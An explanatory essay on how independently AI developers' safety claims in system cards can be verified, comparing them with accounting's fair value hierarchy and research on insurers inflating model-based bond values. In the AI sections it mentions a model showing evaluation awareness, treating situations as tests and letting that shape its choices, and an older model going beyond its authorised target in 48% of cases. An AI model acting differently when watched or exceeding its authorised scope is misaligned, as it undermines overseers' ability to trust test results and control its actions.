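# Grading AI safety evaluation claims by how independently they can be verified

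## Safety claims in AI developers' reports and why they are hard to check

When a company releases a new AI model, it usually publishes a report called a system card (or model card), which describes the model, the tests the company ran on it, and what the company concluded about its dangers. These conclusions are safety claims, meaning public statements about a model's dangerous abilities, behaviour, safeguards or overall risk. Anyone with ordinary access to the model could repeat the tests behind some of these claims, but many others rest on tests that only the company can run, so readers must rely mostly on the company's word.

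### Who writes a system card, and who relies on it

AI developers write the safety reports on their own models. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on its website on 17 November, the day the model launched, with chapters on training data, use of the model inside OpenAI, dangerous abilities and safeguards. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September 2026, is more than 200 pages long. Anthropic ran most of the card's evaluations in-house and brought in outside testers for some. An evaluation here means a whole test, made up of the tasks, a particular version of the model, the settings, a scoring method and a result.

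The developer also reaches the verdict. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Mythos 5 describes the procedure. The company's specialists write up their findings, colleagues comment, and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision. Outside testers contribute evidence but do not make the decision.

The results of safety evaluations affect which safeguards a developer applies. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as able to help people with basic training make known chemical and biological weapons, so it runs real-time filters and controls who may be exempt from them. Anthropic also uses the same evaluations in its compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Buyers read the cards too. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*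 (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) includes this outside use in its definition of a safety claim as one "liable to inform public governance, standards, or procurement decisions".

They also distinguish a test score, which describes how a model performed, from the judgement that the model is safe enough, which is used to justify acting. They argue that in most of machine learning, researchers must disclose more about a result the more it matters, while in AI safety the results that matter more often come with less disclosure. Their ordering is a judgement about types of claim, not a count of actual claims, but one worked example makes it easy to believe.

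### One claim, link by link

In the September card, Anthropic writes, "We have determined that Mythos 5.1 does not cross the CB-2 threshold." CB-2 is Anthropic's label for the ability to replace the few world-class specialists whom even a well-funded team would need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. The evidence comes from experts who tried to plan attacks with the model's help, an exercise in which biologists used it to design a defence for a crop, and two automated tests that Anthropic ran with Dyno Therapeutics.

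One of the automated tests is the easiest to separate into parts. The model receives RNA sequences, each with a score from an unexplained laboratory measurement. It must predict the scores of other sequences, then design new ones that would score high.

| Link | What Anthropic discloses | What an outsider lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | The kind of problem, and that 57 skilled people have attempted it | The sequences |
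| Model version | The final version of Mythos 5.1 | General access: the public version blocks high-risk biology |
| Settings and elicitation | Two hours of tool use, a graphics processor, one million tokens (fragments of text), eight attempts | The exact prompt and the software around the model |
| Scoring | Rank correlation between predicted and true scores; true score of the best design | The answer key |
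| Result | Above the 75th percentile of the human participants on design, above the 90th on prediction | The model's actual answers |
| Threshold | A description in words | Any score that would count as crossing it |
| Conclusion | "Does not cross" | The weight that each piece of evidence carried |

Elicitation is the effort that testers put into drawing out a model's full ability, through prompts, tools, computing budget or extra training.

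This account is fairly open compared with similar ones, but without the tasks, outsiders still cannot rerun the test or judge what it measures. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, examined three developers' reports from spring 2025 and found no example question in any of them. One report described a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons so generally that readers could not tell whether the questions tested recall of facts or the ability to plan.

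A subtler problem is that the tested model may differ from the released one. In the human-run tests of Mythos 5.1, participants generally used an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot, a copy of the model without the safeguards that make it refuse. This is sensible because refusals can make a model look incapable, but the public cannot obtain this copy, and it differs from the product. According to the card's summary, all the evaluations ran on the final snapshot, but the methods pages contradict this. In June, Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that it had not directly compared the helpful-only version of Mythos 5 with the final one, though it expected similar abilities.

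The gap between the tested copy and the released model mattered more by September. Anthropic's conclusion that the model falls short of the CB-2 threshold relies on weaknesses that testers saw, such as poor strategic judgement and a lack of new ideas. Anthropic suspects that these weaknesses are somewhat more pronounced in the helpful-only copy they tested. If so, the released model is a little closer to the threshold than that copy, and only Anthropic can measure how much closer.

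A product can also be safer than the model that was tested. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, tests of the model's conduct as an agent ran without the extra safeguards that the company applies in production, so the product should do better than its scores. Either way, testing the product reveals little about the model underneath the safeguards. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) by SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, gives an example. The group had access to several unreleased variants of OpenAI's model. An early one, with the external filters switched off, rarely refused requests to help evade the screening of DNA orders. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. The versions with full production safeguards had refused all along, so a member of the public trying the same requests on those would have seen neither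 the problem nor the fix.

Changing a test's settings changes the scores, sometimes by as much as the differences that readers care about. When Anthropic updated its software for a virology test, Claude Opus 5 went from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5 from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic does not consider the shifts meaningful, which is plausible given their size, but outsiders have to take its word for it. In June the company disclosed that software errors it had not known about, and that outsiders could not have found, had slightly distorted its earlier results for another model. It published revised scores.

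It is harder still to check whether a test has elicited a model's full ability. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure of the RNA test when given 24 hours, two million tokens and a set of graded earlier attempts to learn from. The card does not indicate where the improvement would stop.

A precise score can still be hard to interpret. Anthropic reported that 43% of transcripts from its behavioural tests of Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more out of 10 for "evaluation awareness", meaning that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice. A judge model assigned the scores based on readings of Mythos 5.2's internal states. The pseudonymous writer cheema (2026) argues in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that confusing wording and incomplete results make it unclear how common evaluation awareness really was.

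The step from results to conclusion is the hardest to check. Anthropic set numerical thresholds for "notable capability" on both automated CB-2 tests, and Mythos 5.1 passed the lower of two thresholds on the RNA test and the only threshold on the other. In the crop exercise, graders could not reliably tell the work of specialists from that of generalists using the model. However, biology experts gave the model a median of 2 out of 4 for the help it provided, and none rated it as equal to a world-leading colleague. Anthropic calls the automated tests necessary but insufficient, and it gave the experts' observations the deciding weight. That may well be right, but the company named no combination of results that would have required the opposite conclusion, so an outsider with every transcript and score still could not derive the conclusion from them.

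Stated thresholds can also change between cards. In June, a model that got past every DNA-screening method for a single pathogen would have counted as a "high concern". In September, the same label required success on all ten pathogens. The change may only clarify loose wording, and Anthropic plans to retire the test anyway, but it does not explain the change where it gives the new definition.

Conclusions about overall risk depend on more steps of this kind. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which the company released in redacted form in August, bases its case about misaligned AI on eight numbered claims, one of which is that the company's own threat modelling is sufficient.

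### Verifiable, verified, independent and valid

A claim is *verifiable* if an outsider could check it, and *verified* once an outsider has. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, take from computer science the narrower idea of reproducibility, which means that an independent team obtains the reported result with the original code and data. The three researchers regard any computation that only its authors can perform as a weak point. When full release is impossible, they propose that reviewers inspect an experiment's logs and recompute its scores from the saved outputs. This would catch honest scoring mistakes, though they concede that somebody could forge the outputs. Outsiders may therefore be able to verify one step behind a claim, such as the scoring, but not another, such as how the outputs were produced.

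A checker is independent to the extent that it is free to reach and publish unwelcome findings. *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024), from NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, contrasts developers' own assessments with those of external third parties, which can verify developers' claims. Advocacy groups quoted in it place contracted vendors between the two, as "second-party" auditors, and distrust them nearly as much as in-house auditors.

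Independence comes in degrees. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, introduced its findings on Mythos 5.2 by disclosing the terms of its work with Anthropic. Anthropic paid nothing, but it provided access to the model and some of the information METR relied on. METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could then review and edit it, and METR approved the final version. Readers can use these details to decide how much to discount the findings.

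A test is *valid* if it measures what the claim says it measures, and neither checking nor independence guarantees that. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its model o3 scored 59% on a virology test, exactly as its predecessor o1 had. SecureBio, which developed the test, could have rerun it, so the claim was verifiable. Had SecureBio done so and found 59% twice, a body independent of OpenAI would have verified it. Anyone who concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1 would still have been misled. OpenAI had used a format with one correct option per question. When SecureBio required the models to pick out every correct option, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may have hit its ceiling. (The question sets also differed slightly.)

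### Reasons for secrecy, and the developer's interest

Some of the withholding is clearly justified. A test of whether a model can slip dangerous DNA past the companies that synthesise it contains instructions for doing so in its tasks and successful answers. Tests of cyberattack pose the same problem. Trade secrets are another common reason for withholding, but Hicsonmez and colleagues are less sympathetic to it. They argue that if a company's paper gives enough detail for others to rebuild the work, secrecy delays them only a little, and if it does not, the paper has little scientific value. They accept, however, that licences, privacy and security sometimes rule out release.

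Contamination is the most awkward reason these claims are hard to check. Once test questions circulate online, later models may train on them, and a high score may then reflect memory instead of skill. Anthropic has high confidence in the two Dyno tests because the sequences are unpublished. This secrecy helps keep the test valid but also stops outsiders from verifying the result, a conflict that would remain even if the developer were more cooperative.

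Still, these reasons don't justify everything developers withhold. Disclosing the number of questions, or the score that would have counted as dangerous, seems unlikely to create a hazard. Reed and colleagues point out that a single sample question, redacted if necessary, would tell readers a lot with little downside. For hazardous material, Vishwarupe and colleagues ask whether a qualified independent party can examine it in confidence, as medical ethics boards examine patients' data. If that is impossible, they want the developer to claim less.

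Developers also have a stake in the results of their safety evaluations. On the launch page for *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI promoted its "most aligned model" with a result from a new test it had built itself. An older model had gone beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases, and the new one did so in 0%. In the sentence reporting this result, OpenAI specified that the older model ran without production safeguards, but not whether the new one did.

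A developer will work for a high score on an ordinary benchmark, but on a test of dangerous abilities, such as weapons development, it would welcome a low score, which half-hearted elicitation can produce. A team under time pressure may look less hard once the results are reassuring, without any dishonesty. There is also evidence of candour. In June Anthropic called its CB-2 verdict "much less clear" than for earlier models, and it restricted access to the model's biological abilities although it judged them to be below the threshold. From outside, though, a careful negative result looks much the same as a careless one.

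### Why finance is a useful comparison

Banks and investment funds have published figures of this kind for decades. When a bank owns an asset that nobody trades, it cannot look up a price, so its staff calculate a value using a model that relies partly on their own assumptions. Shareholders, lenders and regulators act on the reported value, though only the bank can compute it. The staff who produce it may earn more when it is high, and the bank has legitimate commercial reasons to keep the model private.

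The parallel is imperfect because the bank may eventually sell the asset at a price that reveals a bad estimate, while no comparable event will test the claim that a model cannot replace a weapons expert. But finance has had to decide how far to trust such estimates, and its accounting rules classify asset values by the evidence behind them.

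## How accounting grades asset values by the evidence behind them

Accounting's fair value hierarchy sorts asset values into three levels, based on how much the numbers behind each value come from a market rather than from the company reporting it. The hierarchy first appeared in the US standard SFAS 157, and the international standard IFRS 13 later adopted it in nearly the same words.

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes accounting rules for US companies, issued SFAS 157 in September 2006. Two months later, its counterpart for much of the rest of the world, the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), reprinted the text for public comment in *Fair Value Measurements* (2006). There, FASB explains that US rules had several definitions of fair value, with limited guidance on applying them, scattered over many pronouncements. SFAS 157 supplied a single definition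 and a single ranking of evidence for cases where other rules already required or allowed fair value. It did not require companies to report any more assets that way. FASB has since moved the standard into its codified rulebook as ASC 820. The IASB's *IFRS 13 Fair Value Measurement* (2011) supplied a single definition and ranking for the international rules.

Under both standards, fair value is the price a seller would receive for an asset in an orderly sale (not a fire sale) between market participants on the reporting date. The owner's plans for the asset don't matter, so a bank can't value a loan more highly because it intends to keep it. If nobody trades the asset, the bank must still estimate what a buyer would pay.

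The assumptions that go into such an estimate are its inputs. Observable inputs reflect market data from sources independent of the company. Unobservable inputs reflect the company's own view of what buyers would assume. Inputs are therefore classified by the source of the evidence, not its accuracy. A bank may know far more about a borrower than any trader does, but an input based on this private knowledge is still unobservable. Companies must use observable inputs as far as they can.

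### The three Levels

A Level 1 input is an unadjusted price, quoted in an active market, for an identical asset, such as a share in a large listed company. Under IFRS 13, an investor that holds such shares must multiply the quoted price by the number it holds, even if selling the whole holding would push the price down. The resulting value can be higher than what the investor would get from a sale, but anyone can look up the price and repeat the multiplication.

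Level 2 covers other observable inputs, such as prices of similar assets, prices of identical assets in markets with little trading, and published interest rates. An interest-rate swap, in which two parties exchange fixed interest payments for variable ones, is usually Level 2. The contract may have no quoted price, but its value can be calculated from market interest rates. To qualify for Level 2, those rates must be observable for substantially the whole life of the contract.

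Level 3 inputs are unobservable. Examples are the forecasts of growth and profit used to value a stake in a private healthcare company, and the discount applied because the stake is hard to sell. Level 3 assets at 77 major banks reached €726.8 billion at the end of 2023, the highest figure in 11 years of assessments, according to *Global banks boost Level 3 assets to new highs*, an article on the trade website Risk.net.

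Assets of the same type can fall into different Levels. The IFRS Foundation, the IASB's parent body, publishes example accounts for an imaginary company that owns 149 million currency units of residential mortgage-backed securities, which are claims on the payments from a pool of home loans. The company places 24 million of this amount in Level 2 and 125 million in Level 3.

### How a value gets its Level

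The hierarchy ranks inputs, not valuation techniques. *Valuation Techniques*, by the accounting firm Deloitte, quotes an example from ASC 820 in which a company has a contractual right to receive $800 in one year. A comparable right to $1,200 in one year trades at $1,083, so buyers are demanding a return of 10.8%. Dividing $800 by 1.108 gives a value of $722. Every number comes from the contract or the market, which points to Level 2. If the company had relied on its own judgement for the 10.8%, the arithmetic and the answer would be identical, but the value would belong in Level 3.

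Most values combine inputs of different ranks. The whole value takes the Level of the lowest-ranked input that is significant to it. Suppose a company owns shares in a listed business but legally cannot sell them for two years. To value them, it starts from the quoted price of the unrestricted shares and subtracts a discount for the restriction. If the discount is the company's own estimate and makes a significant difference, the value is Level 3, even though it began with a market price.

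Neither standard defines "significant" as a percentage. Both require judgement about the particular asset, and the company makes that judgement first. Relying on judgement seems hard to avoid, since a fixed percentage would suit some assets badly, but it leaves room for choice when an asset is near the boundary.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A bank holds a loan to a private company with three years left to run. The borrower will pay $8 million in interest at the end of each year and repay the $100 million principal at the end of the third. To value the loan by discounted cash flow, the bank reduces each future payment to reflect the wait and the risk of not being paid:

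V = C₁/(1 + r) + C₂/(1 + r)² + C₃/(1 + r)³

V is the value of the loan, C₁ to C₃ are the payments of $8 million, $8 million and $108 million, and r is the discount rate, the annual return that a buyer would demand. To get r, the bank starts with the 3% yield on government bonds with three years to run, which anyone can observe. It then adds a spread, the extra return for the risk that the borrower defaults and for the difficulty of selling the loan.

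If similar loans trade regularly and their prices imply a spread of 5%, then r is 8% and the loan is worth $100 million. If no similar loans trade, the bank's staff must estimate the spread. If they estimate 7%, r is 10% and the loan is worth 7.27 + 6.61 + 81.14, or about $95.0 million.

| Spread | Where it comes from | Discount rate | Value of the loan | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Prices of similar loans | 8% | $100.0 million | 2 |
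| 7% | Staff estimate | 10% | $95.0 million | 3 |
| 9% | A more cautious staff estimate | 12% | $90.4 million | 3 |

The two staff estimates differ by two percentage points, which changes the loan's value by $4.6 million, or nearly 5%. An input with that much effect is hard to call insignificant, so the loan belongs in Level 3, even though the payments and the government bond yield are as reliable as before. If the bank instead used the market spread of 5% and added an unobservable adjustment of 0.05 points for an unusual contract term, the value would fall by only about $0.13 million, and the loan could reasonably stay in Level 2.

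If the bank acquired the loan at fair value, IFRS 13 requires it to calibrate its valuation model to reproduce the price it originally paid. Later estimates then start from a real transaction, though that price becomes less informative over time.

Estimating the spread can take several steps. The IFRS Foundation gives the example of a mortgage-backed security that has almost stopped trading. Its holder starts with a risk-free rate of 3%, adds 2.5 points for the spread when the security was issued, and adds 7 points for the rise in spreads on a comparable index since then. The holder then subtracts half a point for differences between the index and the security, which gives a total of 12%. That half point is the net of two much larger adjustments, a subtraction of 3.5 points and an addition of 3. The addition is the holder's "best estimate" of how much extra return buyers want for an asset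 that is hard to sell.

Two brokers give quotes that imply a return of 15% to 17%, and therefore a lower value. The holder settles on 13%, giving its own estimate more weight because the quotes are not binding offers and it can't examine how the brokers arrived at them. This is a fair reason, but investors reading the holder's accounts have similar trouble examining how it arrived at 13%.

### What companies must disclose about Level 3 values

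Because of that difficulty, the standards require more disclosure for Level 3 than for Levels 1 and 2. IFRS 13, whose disclosure rules the AASB reproduces, requires a company to describe its valuation techniques and inputs for both Level 2 and Level 3. For Level 3, the company must also give figures for the significant unobservable inputs and describe its valuation process. If a reasonably possible alternative assumption would significantly change the value of a financial asset, the company must report by how much. The bank in the invented example would have to disclose the $4.6 million if it regarded 9% as a reasonable alternative to 7%.

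Companies must also itemize the changes in their Level 3 holdings over the year, including any transfers between Levels and the reasons for them. In the specimen accounts, the company's Level 3 mortgage-backed securities grew from 105 million to 125 million. The growth came from 60 million of securities that the company moved down from Level 2 because trading had declined. It also moved 5 million back up, sold 12 million, recorded losses of 23 million and bought none. Without the breakdown, a reader might suppose that the company had bought more of these securities or that they had gained value.

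Some of these requirements came later. SFAS 157 required the breakdown of changes from the start, but its list of disclosures for assets that companies revalue every period did not include figures for the unobservable inputs. *Market pricing of banks' fair value assets reported under SFAS 157* (Goh, Li and colleagues, 2015) cites a researcher's 2008 complaint that Level 3 values were very hard to interpret or compare between companies without such figures. FASB expanded the requirements in 2010 and 2011.

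### How investors price the Levels

SFAS 157 took effect for financial years beginning after 15 November 2007, so many US banks first reported by Level during the financial crisis. Goh and colleagues used these reports to test whether investors trusted the Levels equally. They took 6,893 quarterly observations of US banks from 2008 to 2011 and estimated how much a dollar of reported assets per share at each Level added to a bank's share price, allowing for its other assets, liabilities and earnings. Over the whole period, a dollar of Level 1 assets added $1.02, a dollar of Level 2 assets $0.96 and a dollar of Level 3 assets $0.87.

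| Year | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | $0.96 | $0.85 | $0.79 |
| 2009 | $1.07 | $0.96 | $0.85 |
| 2010 | $1.04 | $1.00 | $0.88 |
| 2011 | $1.00 | $0.95 | $0.88 |

The gap between Level 1 and Level 3 widened from 17 cents in 2008 to 22 in 2009, then narrowed to 12 in 2011 as markets calmed. By then it was no longer statistically significant, though this doesn't show that it had disappeared. The exact cents also deserve some caution, because the steady decline from Level 1 to Level 3 did not appear when Goh and colleagues divided the figures by each bank's total assets instead of its number of shares.

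Investors would have paid much less than 87 cents on the dollar if they had believed that Level 3 values were fictitious. A low rank means that a value is uncertain, not that it is false. Part of the discount may also reflect the difficulty of selling Level 3 assets quickly, rather than doubt about their reported values.

Some of it may still reflect suspicion of the banks. Goh and colleagues tested for this by checking whether investors applied a larger discount to banks that reported gains on Level 3 assets, and found no difference. Robinson, Smith and Valencia (2018), in *Does Managerial Opportunism Explain the Differential Pricing of Level 3 Fair Value*, looked instead at banks with a motive to exaggerate. Among 266 US banks, those close to an important target for their capital, the cushion that absorbs losses, reported higher unrealised gains on Level 3 assets. Investors discounted these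 banks' Level 3 assets further. The targets were the researchers' own estimates, because banks do not publish them. Even so, this is probably the better test, since plenty of banks report gains honestly. Robinson and colleagues also found that the behaviour diminished after FASB expanded the disclosures. (How banks and funds inflated such values is the subject of the next section.)

Later research mostly agrees that the gap has narrowed. Filip, Hammami and colleagues (2021), in *The Value Relevance of Fair Value Levels*, studied banks under US and international rules and found that reported values at all three Levels became more relevant to share prices over time, and that the differences in relevance between Levels shrank. They credit this to experience with fair value accounting and to the additional disclosures. *Convergence in Motion*, a review that pools earlier studies, reports that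 Level 3 values remain less relevant than the others overall, but that the difference has been shrinking.

But the improvement may not hold in a crisis. Chen and Lin (2026), in *How does the market assess unobservable fair value gains or losses?*, followed 355 US banks from 2008 to 2022. Share returns generally moved with the gains and losses banks reported from unobservable inputs, and more strongly with losses than with gains. In volatile periods investors responded negatively to these figures, which Chen and Lin interpret as scepticism about the valuations.

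Trust in the lower Levels also varies with how well a country protects investors. Siekkinen (2015), in *Value relevance of fair values in different investor protection environments*, compared financial firms in 34 countries. In countries with strong or moderate investor protection, values at all three Levels mattered to share prices, but in countries with weak protection, only Level 1 values did. Investors in those countries seem to have disregarded even Level 2 values, which rest on market data but still depend on the company to apply that data honestly.

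## How model-based asset valuations were gamed

Companies have inflated model-based valuations by choosing favourable inputs, by misstating how much market evidence supports a value, by switching between outside pricing firms, and probably by buying assets that few others could value. In one case the founder of an investment firm tampered with the outside service that valued his funds.

Much of the evidence comes from US life insurers, which must give state regulators a value for every bond they own and disclose where the value came from. Several insurers often own the same bond, so researchers can compare their valuations. The published accounts of banks and hedge funds rarely allow this. Such comparisons can show that companies overvalue assets when they benefit from it, but seldom show whether anyone meant to deceive.

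### Inflated inputs

A US life insurer normally carries a corporate bond in its regulatory accounts at book value, which is roughly what it paid. A fall in the market price does not change this value until the bond counts as permanently impaired, usually because the borrower has become less likely to pay. The insurer must then write the bond down to fair value. It reports a fair value for every bond alongside the book value so that regulators can spot impaired ones.

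Write-downs hurt because regulators judge an insurer by this ratio:

capital ratio = (assets − liabilities) / required capital

Insurers have little capital relative to their assets. A hypothetical insurer with $100 billion of assets and $92 billion of liabilities has $8 billion of capital. Writing the assets down by 1% removes $1 billion, or an eighth of that capital. If rating agencies also downgrade the bonds it holds, its required capital rises, and the ratio of its capital to required capital falls further.

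An insurer is supposed to use its own valuation model only when it cannot get a traded price or an outside quote for a bond. Sen and Sharma (2020), in *Internal Models, Make Believe Prices, and Bond Market Cornering*, studied 19,259 corporate bonds that life insurers held in 2008 and found that, for nearly 40% of them, at least one insurer had used its own model. Among the largest companies, Ameriprise used its own model for its whole corporate bond portfolio, MetLife for 42%, and the teachers' insurer TIAA for less than 1%.

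Sen and Sharma converted each reported value into a credit spread over government bonds, so a lower spread means a higher value. In normal years, bonds valued by internal models had about the same spreads as bonds with outside prices. In 2008, spreads rose sharply on both, but those on internally valued bonds ended up about 2.2 percentage points lower than those on similar bonds with outside prices. That made their reported values about $8 higher per $100 of face value.

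"Similar" here means similar in rating and maturity, and bonds without a market price may differ in other ways. Sen and Sharma therefore also compared the values that different insurers reported for the same bond on the same date. In their illustration, insurer A bought a bond at $70 and insurer B bought it at $80. The bond traded at $90 in 2007 but was worth only $60 in 2008. Both insurers should then report $60, but to avoid a write-down, A needs to report about $70 and B about $80. The price an insurer paid years earlier doesn't affect the bond's current value, so a link between purchase prices and reported values suggests that the insurers were protecting their book values.

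Sen and Sharma found that among insurers using internal valuation models, those that had paid more for a bond reported a higher value for it in 2008. For each extra percentage point of spread at purchase, which means a lower price, an insurer reported a spread about 0.3 points higher. Among insurers that used outside prices, the purchase price made no difference. The link between purchase price and reported value was strongest among insurers short of capital.

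Sen and Sharma found the link with the purchase price only in 2008 and 2009, but innocent explanations for it should apply in every year. An insurer may have calibrated its valuation model to the price it paid, or it may have been optimistic about a borrower at the start and stayed optimistic.

They also measured how far internal valuations differed from outside prices in several kinds of comparison:

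| Comparison in 2008 | How much lower the internally valued spread was (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Bonds of similar rating and maturity | 2.2 |
| Different bonds from the same issuer | 0.4 |
| The same bond, among insurers short of capital | Up to 1.2 |
| The same bond, with two holders using different methods | About 1.5 |
| Bonds rated BBB | 1.0 |
| Bonds rated BB | 2.9 |
| Bonds rated B or below | 8.5 |
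| Foreign bonds | 2.3 |
| A company's only bond | 2.5 |
| Bonds of private companies | 3.2 |
| Privately placed bonds | 3.9 |

The safest bonds, those rated A or better, had no gap. The gap was widest on risky bonds, which were most likely to need a write-down, and above average on opaque bonds, which have few market prices to compare with.

Sen and Sharma think the gap between bonds from the same issuer is small because insurers held back when a sister bond had a market price that a regulator could look up. But some of the 2.2 points may also reflect differences between issuers that credit ratings miss. The same-bond figures avoid this problem, so they are a safer guide.

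To estimate how much capital the insurers should have lost, Sen and Sharma first estimated the true value of each internally valued bond. They used the lowest outside price that any other insurer had used for the same bond. If there was none, they applied the average price fall among bonds of similar rating and maturity. They then used past write-downs to find how far below book value a bond's fair value typically was when insurers wrote it down, which was 15% for a BB bond. A BB bond with a book value of $100 and a true value of $80 therefore needed a $20 write-down, while one worth $90 needed none.

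On this basis, insurers failed to declare between $9 billion and $18 billion of lost capital, a range that Sen and Sharma kept in their July 2020 revision. The lower figure is better supported because it covers only bonds for which another insurer had an outside price. The industry reported that its capital fell by 11% in 2008, but the estimates imply a fall of 14% to 16%. They may overstate the shortfall because they treat the lowest outside price as the true value, but they also leave out any inflation in values that insurers got from brokers.

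Oh (2021), in *Discussion of Sen and Sharma (2020)*, asked whether the insurers might just have had bad valuation models. A model that depends on something like liquidity, which dries up only in a crisis, could diverge from outside prices in the same years that Sen and Sharma saw a gap. If the error were larger for badly damaged bonds, Sen and Sharma's statistical controls would not remove it. Oh suggested asking insurers what goes into their models and why some use them when outside prices exist. Oh was "not yet convinced (but almost!)" that the gap was due to misreporting.

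A bad model does not easily explain why the errors followed each insurer's purchase price and need for capital. But Sen and Sharma had the insurers' reported values, not the spreadsheets or emails behind them, so the pattern they found fits deliberate inflation without proving it. Someone under pressure to avoid a write-down might also choose the most hopeful of several defensible assumptions and sincerely believe it.

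### Misreported rank

An insurer that estimates an asset's value itself can also misstate the asset's Level. Investors discounted Level 3 assets more than Level 2 assets during the crisis, so a company has a reason to classify an asset as Level 2 rather than Level 3.

In *Strategic estimation of asset fair values*, Hanley, Jagolinzer and Nikolova (2018) looked for inflated valuations among US insurers. They measured inflation as the difference between one insurer's value for a security and the consensus, which was the most common value among all the insurers that held it. The consensus appears to be a decent benchmark. In *Fair Value Opinion Shopping or Unbiased Reporting?*, a later working paper that uses the same measure, Hanley and colleagues found no significant difference between the consensus and the prices of large year-end trades for corporate bonds that had such prices.

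Some insurers placed a security in Level 3 although the consensus among its holders was Level 2 and other holders had found market data to value it. These insurers reported more inflated values and were more likely to have produced those values themselves.

Publicly listed insurers that inflated values through their own estimates instead reported Level 2 inputs, which may have helped them avoid detection. A reader who saw "Level 2" would have expected the number to be based on market data, when the insurer had estimated it itself.

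Self-estimated values were higher whatever Level the insurer reported, so readers would have learned more from knowing who produced a value than from knowing its Level. But insurers self-estimated only about 5.6% of their fixed-income securities in the data that Hanley and colleagues used, which ran from 2012 to 2014. Their measure cannot detect inflation that most holders of a security share, and it does not work for a security that only one insurer holds.

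Hanley and colleagues found that insurers with stronger incentives to look healthy were more likely to make their own estimates, which inflated values more across their portfolios. This is again consistent with a deliberate strategy. But honest accountants can disagree about whether an unobservable input is significant enough to put a value in Level 3, and Hanley and colleagues wrote only that the Level 2 labels "potentially obfuscate detection". Their evidence supports suspicion of the insurers as a group but doesn't establish that any particular insurer was deceitful.

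### Changing the outside pricer

Insurers take more than nine-tenths of their fixed-income values from outside sources such as pricing services and brokers, but this doesn't fully prevent gaming. Many bonds trade less than once a day, and outside firms can reasonably disagree about their value. An insurer that dislikes one firm's value can switch to another firm, a practice researchers call opinion shopping.

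*Third-Party Source Switches* (Koo, Sivaramakrishnan and Zhao, 2023) examined how US life insurers did this between 2014 and 2017. An insurer may have a good reason to switch, such as finding that its current source is inaccurate. To tell the motives apart, the earlier working paper compared each insurer's values with the consensus before and after a switch. An insurer that wanted accuracy should move to a higher-pricing source when its value was too low and to a lower-pricing one when its value was too high. An opinion shopper would move to higher-pricing sources even if its values were already too high.

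*Fair Value Opinion Shopping or Unbiased Reporting?* reports that about 70% of insurers switched their source of fair values at some point, and that switches affected 12.4% of securities on average. Switches to sources that gave lower values mostly looked like attempts at accuracy, but switches to sources that gave higher values could also have been opinion shopping, which means choosing a source because its values are favourable. Insurers were quicker to correct a value that was too low than one that was too high, and upward switches reduced both the chance and the size of later write-downs. The behaviour looked most like opinion shopping at insurers short of capital, and for bonds whose fair value had already dropped below book value.

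The published version covers 662,528 yearly observations of individual securities and reaches a stronger conclusion. According to *How insurers inflate bond values to mask underperformance*, an article from Koo's university, CUHK Business School, opinion shopping was the dominant motive when sources gave conflicting estimates. The five largest of the 280 sources in use had 63.2% of the market. The quality of estimates fell more when insurers switched to smaller firms than when they switched to one of those five. A small pricing firm may depend heavily on keeping its clients happy, though it may also just have less data.

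Insurers also tended to switch blocks of securities together. Koo and colleagues interpret this as an attempt to make the switches less obvious to regulators and auditors. The inference seems shaky, because an insurer changing suppliers for ordinary business reasons would also move many securities at once. The reluctance to correct values that were too high is better evidence of a motive.

CUHK Business School adds that Koo's team interviewed several state regulators, many of whom acknowledged that some insurers may inflate values opportunistically. Two experiments in *Fair Value Opinion Shopping* (Salzsieder, 2016) offer more direct evidence about how managers behave. The experiments found that managers shop for valuations, particularly when they don't have to tell the board or the auditors. This makes deliberate shopping by insurers more plausible, but it cannot show why a particular insurer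 changed its source. The working paper acknowledges that opinion shopping may have causes other than a wish to avoid write-downs.

Insurers did this under a rule that made them disclose the source of each security's value. Companies in most other industries disclose much less, and Koo suspects that they shop more as a result. Researchers would need the missing disclosures to test that guess.

### Moving into assets that are hard to check

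All three studies compare the value a company assigns to an asset with someone else's value for it. If a company is the only holder of a bond that never trades, there is no other value to compare. Sen and Sharma argue that insurers responded by changing what they bought.

In 2008, more than 46% of the corporate bonds in the sample were each held by only one insurer. Bonds held by one or two insurers traded about seven times a month during the crisis, compared with 64 times for bonds held by more. Internal valuation models also produced the most favorable values for these thinly held bonds, whose reported spreads rose by about 0.6 percentage points less than those of internally valued bonds with more holders. Closer supervision by a state was associated with less misreporting only where several insurers held the same bond, because regulators could then compare the insurers' valuations.

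To test whether this influenced purchases, Sen and Sharma used a 2008 rule change. Until then, insurers got their valuations through a central office run by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the state regulators' body. The change let them go directly to outside sources or use their own valuation models. Sen and Sharma compared the insurers that had relied most on internal models with those that had relied least, before and after the change.

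The median heavy user already had 40% of its corporate bond portfolio in opaque bonds, compared with 18% for the median light user, and 25% in bonds with at most two insurer holders, compared with 7%. This proves little, because insurers that own opaque bonds have more need of internal models. But the difference grew after 2008. Relative to light users, heavy users increased their opaque bonds by close to 2% of total assets and their bonds with few holders by 1.9%.

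Heavy users also took larger shares of small bond issues, especially among new purchases. Sen and Sharma call this "cornering". Owning most of a small issue costs relatively little and leaves few bonds for other investors to trade and so set a market price. Owning most of a large issue would concentrate too much of the insurer's money in one borrower.

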